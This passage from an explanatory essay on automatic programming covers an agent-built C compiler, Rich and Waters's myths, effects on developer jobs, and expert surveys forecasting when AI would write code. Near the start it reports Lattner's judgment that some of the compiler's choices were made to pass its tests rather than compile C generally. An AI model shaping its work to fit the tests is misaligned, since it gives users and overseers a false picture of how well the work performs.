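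Even with every optimization on, the new compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with every optimization off. This would not have satisfied Backus, whose team feared that FORTRAN would fail if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones. The compiler also relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini could not get the agents past some of these limits, and toward the end, new features often broke old ones. An older model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test collections but could not build any large real project.

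Backus's team took years rather than weeks to build FORTRAN, but they were inventing much of what they needed. Lattner (2026), who started the LLVM compiler system, judged in *The Claude C Compiler* that the source code of LLVM and GCC was clearly in the model's training data. He compared the compiler to what a strong team of undergraduates might build, and saw nothing new in its design. He also thought that several choices served to pass the tests rather than to compile C in general, so the compiler would do worse on programs unlike those in the tests.

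C is a favorable case because it has a detailed written standard, large test collections and a trusted compiler that can supply the right answer. Few requests for software come with all of these. The experiment shows how far agents could get in early 2026 when the specification, the tests and a source of correct answers already existed.

### Rich and Waters's myths

Rich and Waters rejected six beliefs about automatic programming as myths in 1992, and the experience of programmers now bears on all six.

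Barstow was right that a system for end users needs knowledge of their field, but wrong to infer that it must be specific to one field. Language models acquired knowledge of many fields in pretraining. The knowledge they still lack is mostly local. For example, the programmers in METR's first trial knew things about their projects that were not written in any file, and a model cannot learn those from the web.

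Rich and Waters thought it impossible for a system to serve end users, cover every field and need no human help, because no machine could be an expert in everything. That reason has largely gone. A person who knows no programming can now get all three for small programs, such as a web page or a script that reorganizes files. The evidence so far is against full automation of larger software. The engineers studied in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control (2025)* planned the work before they let an agent start, checked everything it produced, and found agents suitable for well-described, simple tasks but not for complex ones. The range of tasks that agents can finish alone has grown since then.

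Nothing has weakened Rich and Waters's claim that requirements cannot be complete. Three engineers had checked each task in SWE-bench Verified for missing requirements, yet audits found that many descriptions still omitted something the tests required. Rich and Waters wanted machines to make a good-faith effort to do what the user meant. Models often do this, for example by guessing sensible behavior that a request leaves out. But a compiler shaped to fit its tests comes close to what Rich and Waters feared, a system that satisfies only the literal requirement.

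Rich and Waters also argued that programming does not run in one direction, from requirement to program. They were right about this too, although agents now carry out many of the rounds of revision themselves. One senior engineer at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that a coding task often took 5 to 10 prompts to clarify and several more to report errors, at 10 to 15 minutes a round. The engineer still found this worthwhile because it left time to review other people's work between prompts. Rich and Waters had predicted that programmers would need as much *regression testing* as before, to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Carlini had to add stricter checks of this kind when his agents kept breaking the compiler.

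Large projects have not disappeared either. Programmers have used the new tools to write far more code, much as Rich and Waters expected when they said that demand for software would grow. The sixteen agents also needed much of what large human teams need, including shared notes, a way to divide tasks and software to combine their changes, but one person directed them. Stripe said in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had converted a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months. That is a customer's account in a product announcement, and conversion is unusually repetitive work. If such cases become common, projects will stay large while their human teams shrink, which Rich and Waters did not foresee.

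### Is programming coming to an end?

The remaining belief, that there will be no more programming, is the hardest to judge, partly because "programming" can mean two things. Rich and Waters meant the work someone has to do to state carefully what is wanted, find out why the result is wrong, and keep it working as needs change. By that definition programming continues, and people who describe apps to a chatbot now do it too, as spreadsheet users did before them. If programming means writing code by hand, it is declining fast. One developer with 20 years' experience, surveyed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, said they would never go back to writing code by hand.

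The Danish computer scientist Hans Hüttel, in *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models* (2025), argues that language models will not make programming obsolete. One of his reasons is that program synthesis in general is undecidable, so no language model can solve every case. This is true but settles little, because the same limit applies to human programmers if their reasoning is a procedure, and their job doesn't require them to solve every possible problem. An argument about jobs has to compare people and machines on the programs that customers want. Hüttel's practical argument, that somebody has to decide what a program should do and judge whether it does so, is stronger. The estimates by Demirer and colleagues support it for now, since human effort limits how much of the new code reaches users.

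It is unclear whether that effort will employ as many people. Lattner expects cheaper code to lead to more software rather than fewer programmers, as it did after compilers were introduced. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), an early study of US payroll records, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while older developers fared much better. AI is one possible cause, but technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose. Such cuts tend to hit new graduates first.

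Enrollment in US computing programs has recently declined, possibly because students are reacting to the same news. Enrollment reflects what students expect of the job market, and they could be wrong. If they are, there will be a shortage of young programmers in a few years.

In the trials, less experienced freelancers gained more from Copilot in 2022, and junior engineers at Microsoft gained more from agents in 2026 than their mid-level colleagues did. Employers could respond by hiring more juniors, because each produces more with an agent, or fewer, because a senior programmer with an agent may no longer need to hand simple tasks to anyone. Some of the Microsoft engineers worried that juniors who rely on agents would never develop the judgment to notice poor code.

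## Who was surprised: forecasts and testimony

By 2026, agents were writing much of the new code at some large companies. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and four colleagues had asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Only one was to write a program: "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort".

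AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the rest of the wording. Respondents were to suppose that the system received only "a specification of what counts as a sorted list" and "several examples of lists undergoing sorting by quicksort". Quicksort picks one item, separates the others into smaller and larger ones, and does the same to each part. An example might show 3, 1, 4, 2 being split around the 3, with 1 and 2 on one side and 4 on the other. The request combined a specification with traces like those PSI users could supply in the 1970s. A task counted as feasible once a leading lab could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

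### Two ways of asking

AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach each of three probabilities, and asked the other half for the probability by each of three dates. The table shows the median answers for the Python program and for folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee.

| | Python program | Folding laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 3 | 2 |
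| Years until an even chance | 10 | 5.5 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 20 | 10 |
| Chance within 10 years | 50% | 55% |
| Chance within 20 years | 79% | 95% |
| Chance within 50 years | 90% | 99% |

For Python, the two halves agree on an even chance within ten years. They disagree widely on laundry, with one half giving a 90 percent chance within ten years and the other 55 percent. The laundry robot leads by four and a half years in the upper rows, but by only five percentage points at the ten-year mark in the lower rows. Most respondents never compared the two tasks, because each received only four, chosen at random.

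The random assignment also made the samples small. If all 352 respondents answered four of the 32 tasks, each task had 44 answers, or 22 for each way of asking. The ten-year forecast for Python therefore comes from about two dozen people.

Wording affected the broader forecasts even more. AI Impacts asked experts when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer gave a 50% chance within 40 years. When the question was about every *occupation*, the median was 90 years. The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), suspects that many of the experts had never thought about these questions in such terms and made up an answer on the spot. He compares them with poll respondents whose views shift when a single word changes.

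### When the Python forecast came true

Alexander went through the 32 tasks in June 2023 and judged that AI had met the Python one in 2021, the year Codex was released. The survey's definition of "feasible" would put the date about a year earlier, around the release of GPT-3. The median respondent had given a 10 percent chance within three years of the survey and 50 percent within ten. A straight line between those points gives 16 to 21 percent for the four to five years it took. AI therefore met the task before the median respondent's 50 percent date, but well within the range that these researchers thought possible.

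A strict reader could object that Codex did not meet the conditions. The task said that the system had only a specification and some examples, but Codex had been trained on a huge number of public Python files, which must include many sorting programs. A system with nothing else would have to work out the algorithm, which is close to what Summers's THESYS did for simpler functions. Nobody knows whether the respondents understood the condition this way or took it to describe only the request, which would put Codex in the position of any human programmer who has read a textbook.

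Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, also judged that the task had been met by February 2023. He gave the experts a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21 over all 32 tasks. They would have done worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times nearer or further away, and worse still, scoring 0.31, if their dates had been shuffled among the tasks.

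The Python task was one of the experts' worse results under this scoring. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the experts had stated, so an event with a 10 percent chance after three years and 50 percent after ten counted as 10 percent at his cutoff of 5.5 years. The event happened, so the squared error was 0.9², or 0.81. He acknowledged that this rounding penalized the experts unfairly, but he also found that AI had moved faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in playing games and controlling robots. In Alexander's list, the laundry task was still unachieved in 2023, two years after its forecast date.

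### The same question in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts asked almost the same questions again between June and August 2022, when GitHub had just opened Copilot to the public. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 738 researchers replied, 17 percent of those contacted. The median respondent still gave AI even odds of writing the Python program by 2025, about four years after the point when Alexander thinks it first could.

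He considered whether the question had confused people, since nobody expects a survey to ask when something will happen that has already happened. To check, he looked at five tasks that his judges said ChatGPT could do. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, so these questions could not have caused the same confusion, and the right answer was a few months. The median forecasts ranged from four to ten years. Confusion may have contributed to the Python answer, but the experts were also underestimating language models in general.

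Alexander offers another explanation. Forecasters with no firm view may pick a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard but solvable problem, such as ten years, whatever the current year is. Over the six years between surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, which partly fits this explanation. But the Python forecast was one of only five out of 32 that moved earlier, from 2026 to 2025, so the expected wait fell from ten years to three. These respondents had noticed progress on code but underestimated it.

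The third survey took place in October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported 2,778 responses, with around 250 estimates for each task. They fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves over both ways of asking. This gave the Python program even odds by about 2025, compared with about 2027 in the 2022 survey. Alexander's date of 2025 for the 2022 survey differs from this 2027 figure because it is a simple median.

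The shift may not be real, because a direct comparison of the two surveys put the 2023 forecast about two and a half years earlier, with an uncertainty range from half a year later to nearly six years earlier. Even with 250 answers, it is hard to tell how much GPT-4 changed researchers' minds about one task. Some may not have changed their minds because no model wrote "concise, efficient" code every time, and the question did not say how often a model had to succeed.

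### Tasks soon, jobs much later

The 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, from scratch and with no further human help once it had the specifications. Yet when 774 of them were asked to name an existing occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the physical, life and social sciences with 77 and health care with 56.

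This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI researchers thought programming was safe from automation. The 91 answers came from about 12 percent of the people in that part of the survey. The category also includes mathematicians and computer scientists, so some respondents may have meant their own profession rather than ordinary programming. The two answers are also compatible, since someone can expect a machine to build a payment site within five years and still expect people to decide for decades what to build and whether it works. Rich and Waters had similarly separated writing code from the rest of programming.

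None of these surveys included a question about how a machine would come to write programs. A respondent who expected machines to write Python by 2026 might have had a neural synthesizer in mind, or a search, or a large text predictor. The surveys also mostly reached people who publish at machine learning conferences, while much program synthesis research appears at programming languages conferences. The dates therefore measure surprise at the speed of progress but are little evidence of surprise at the method.

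### Forecasts about scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores leave less to interpretation. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest with skilled forecasters, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. They predicted that a year later the best model would solve about 13 percent of MATH, a set of contest problems for strong high school students, and thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The best model solved 50 percent. Steinhardt's own forecast had been lower than theirs, though he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. MATH is not a programming test, but the models tested on it were general text predictors of the same kind as GPT-3.

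Forecasters did better on code when they had a recent score to start from. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairs to real software, was fairly close to the 2025 result. On Cybench, a test of computer security skills, the median forecast was 62 percent and the best model scored 82 percent.

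People were also far too confident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked his readers what share of human contestants the best available AI would beat in a recognized programming contest by 2027. They had to give a range they were 90 percent sure contained the answer. They could have answered 0 to 100, but most ranges were narrow, and they differed so much that no possible result fell inside more than half of them.

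### A project of its own

Plans also show what people expected, because they are written before the outcome. In June 2016, as the first survey was closing, OpenAI (2016) published technical goals that included a household robot, an agent that understands language, and a single agent that plays many games, but not programming. The language goal covered conversation, reading documents and following complex instructions, and OpenAI expected it to need "new learning algorithms and paradigms".

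Programming appeared five weeks later in *Special projects* (Sutskever, Amodei and Altman, 2016), which invited machine learning experts to apply to work on four problems. The second was to "Build an agent to win online programming competitions." The others were to detect secret AI breakthroughs, to defend computers against AI-assisted hackers, and to build a large simulation with many agents. The post added only one sentence about the programming project, which said that a program able to write other programs would obviously be very powerful.

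All three authors later led work on general language models, but that does not make the list a clear misjudgment. The projects were divided by problem, and two projects can share a method. In June OpenAI had said that it wanted its projects to produce general learning algorithms and that progress on one would probably help the others, so its leaders did expect general methods to matter. But neither post suggests that the project on language might also achieve the goal of the one on programming.

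OpenAI reached the goal in a match against people as well as in the simulated contests where o3 excelled. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports a 2026 exhibition match against the finalists of a world championship in Japan. OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and beat every human. The organizers had offered 600,000 yen to anyone who won the contest and also beat the machine.

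### People who said they were surprised

The best-known testimony comes from The New York Times, which reported in September 2021 that GPT-3's short programs had surprised its own builders. This is the reporter Cade Metz's summary, not a quotation, so it does not show how many of them were surprised, or whether they were surprised that GPT-3 could write code at all or that it wrote it so well. The article adds that the model had apparently learned from the many programs posted on the internet. This explanation makes the ability seem much less mysterious, and makes it hard to recover how it looked beforehand.

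When DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked through some of its contest problems and called the result astounding on his blog. Others were pointing out that the system was only a middling contestant and needed enormous numbers of attempts. Aaronson compared them to people who meet a dog that speaks English and complain that it isn't much of an orator. He was judging AlphaCode against the state of AI when he was a student, more than twenty years earlier. That comparison is a fair measure of the field's progress, but it is not an earlier forecast of his that proved wrong.

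The blog Planned Obsolescence collected more testimony in 2023. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and said the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard. The blog's lead writer, who awards research grants, had also talked to many researchers who were surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning, even after using the free version of ChatGPT. These conversations are the testimony most relevant to code, but they were private, and the writer doesn't say how many researchers were not surprised.

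Evan Pu gives the clearest account of changed plans among people who built synthesizers. NEAR paid programmers for training data in 2018, which is better evidence than a later recollection because it shows what the founders believed when they could still lose money by being wrong.

### People who expected something like it

A few people had anticipated part of it, beginning with Hindle and colleagues, who studied how predictable code is. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, trained a small neural network to predict the next character in the Linux source code. The network wrote pages of C with sensible indentation, matching brackets and comments in the right places. It also used undefined variables, and Karpathy did not think the code would compile.

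Karpathy had used the same kind of network on Shakespeare and Wikipedia pages, with nothing in it designed for programming. In that respect his experiment resembled GPT-3 much more than DeepCoder, which came a year later. He presented it as a demonstration of what such networks could learn from text and did not predict that a larger one would write working programs on request. A reader in 2015 could reasonably have concluded that the approach learned what code looks like but not what it means.

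The broadest argument made in advance came from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computing power keep outperforming methods built on human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. His argument implies most of what followed in programming, but he did not apply it to programming or give a date. Others had similar hopes for scaling, which means making models and their training data larger. They expected steadily better prediction of text, but better prediction does not by itself show which abilities will come with it or when.

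Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, has a dated record of some of this thinking. On one question, users forecast when a single AI would pass a set of tests that included the SAT and video games. The combined forecast moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, then gradually moved later again. In April 2022 it moved sharply earlier, after Google reported that a larger model, PaLM, had improved roughly as earlier work on scaling predicted. One highly ranked user complained that the other forecasters had been "wildly out of line with progress" all along. As Alexander notes, the PaLM result mostly confirmed what many of them already suspected, yet it moved the forecast by years.

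By late 2019 some machine learning researchers had also changed their expectations about writing. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), 296 of them gave AI even odds of writing a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transformer-based language models may explain the change. The later survey predates GPT-3, so that model's release in 2020 did not surprise everyone equally.

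Researchers who defend the older methods today mostly make a different claim from the one their field made before 2020. Philipp and Polgreen, for example, combine provers or search with language models, and neither says that a machine needs a prover or a special language to write an ordinary program. They may well be right, but that would not vindicate the earlier expectation, because nobody in the debates of the 1970s or 2010s planned on a general text model writing the programs.

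### Memory and selection

Most of the testimony was given after the event, when it is easy to misremember. Someone impressed by GPT-3 in 2020 may later recall being astonished or having expected it, whichever makes the better story. People who turned out to be right also get more attention than those who were equally confident and wrong. Karpathy's experiment is famous partly because of what came later, while many other striking demonstrations from 2015 led nowhere.

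Reporters have reason to prefer surprised researchers, because one who calls a new system breathtaking makes a better article than one who says it performed about as expected. A grant-maker hears from academics who want to talk about AI's progress, and those may be the ones it unsettled most.

The surveys avoid these problems but have a selection effect that matters for code in particular. Only 15 percent of the people contacted in 2023 took part, although each was offered $50 for a survey that took most respondents about 16 minutes. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents and found that researchers in industry were only 61 percent as likely to respond as the average. Companies had built GPT-3, Codex and GPT-4, so the survey underrepresents the researchers best placed to know what the next model could do.
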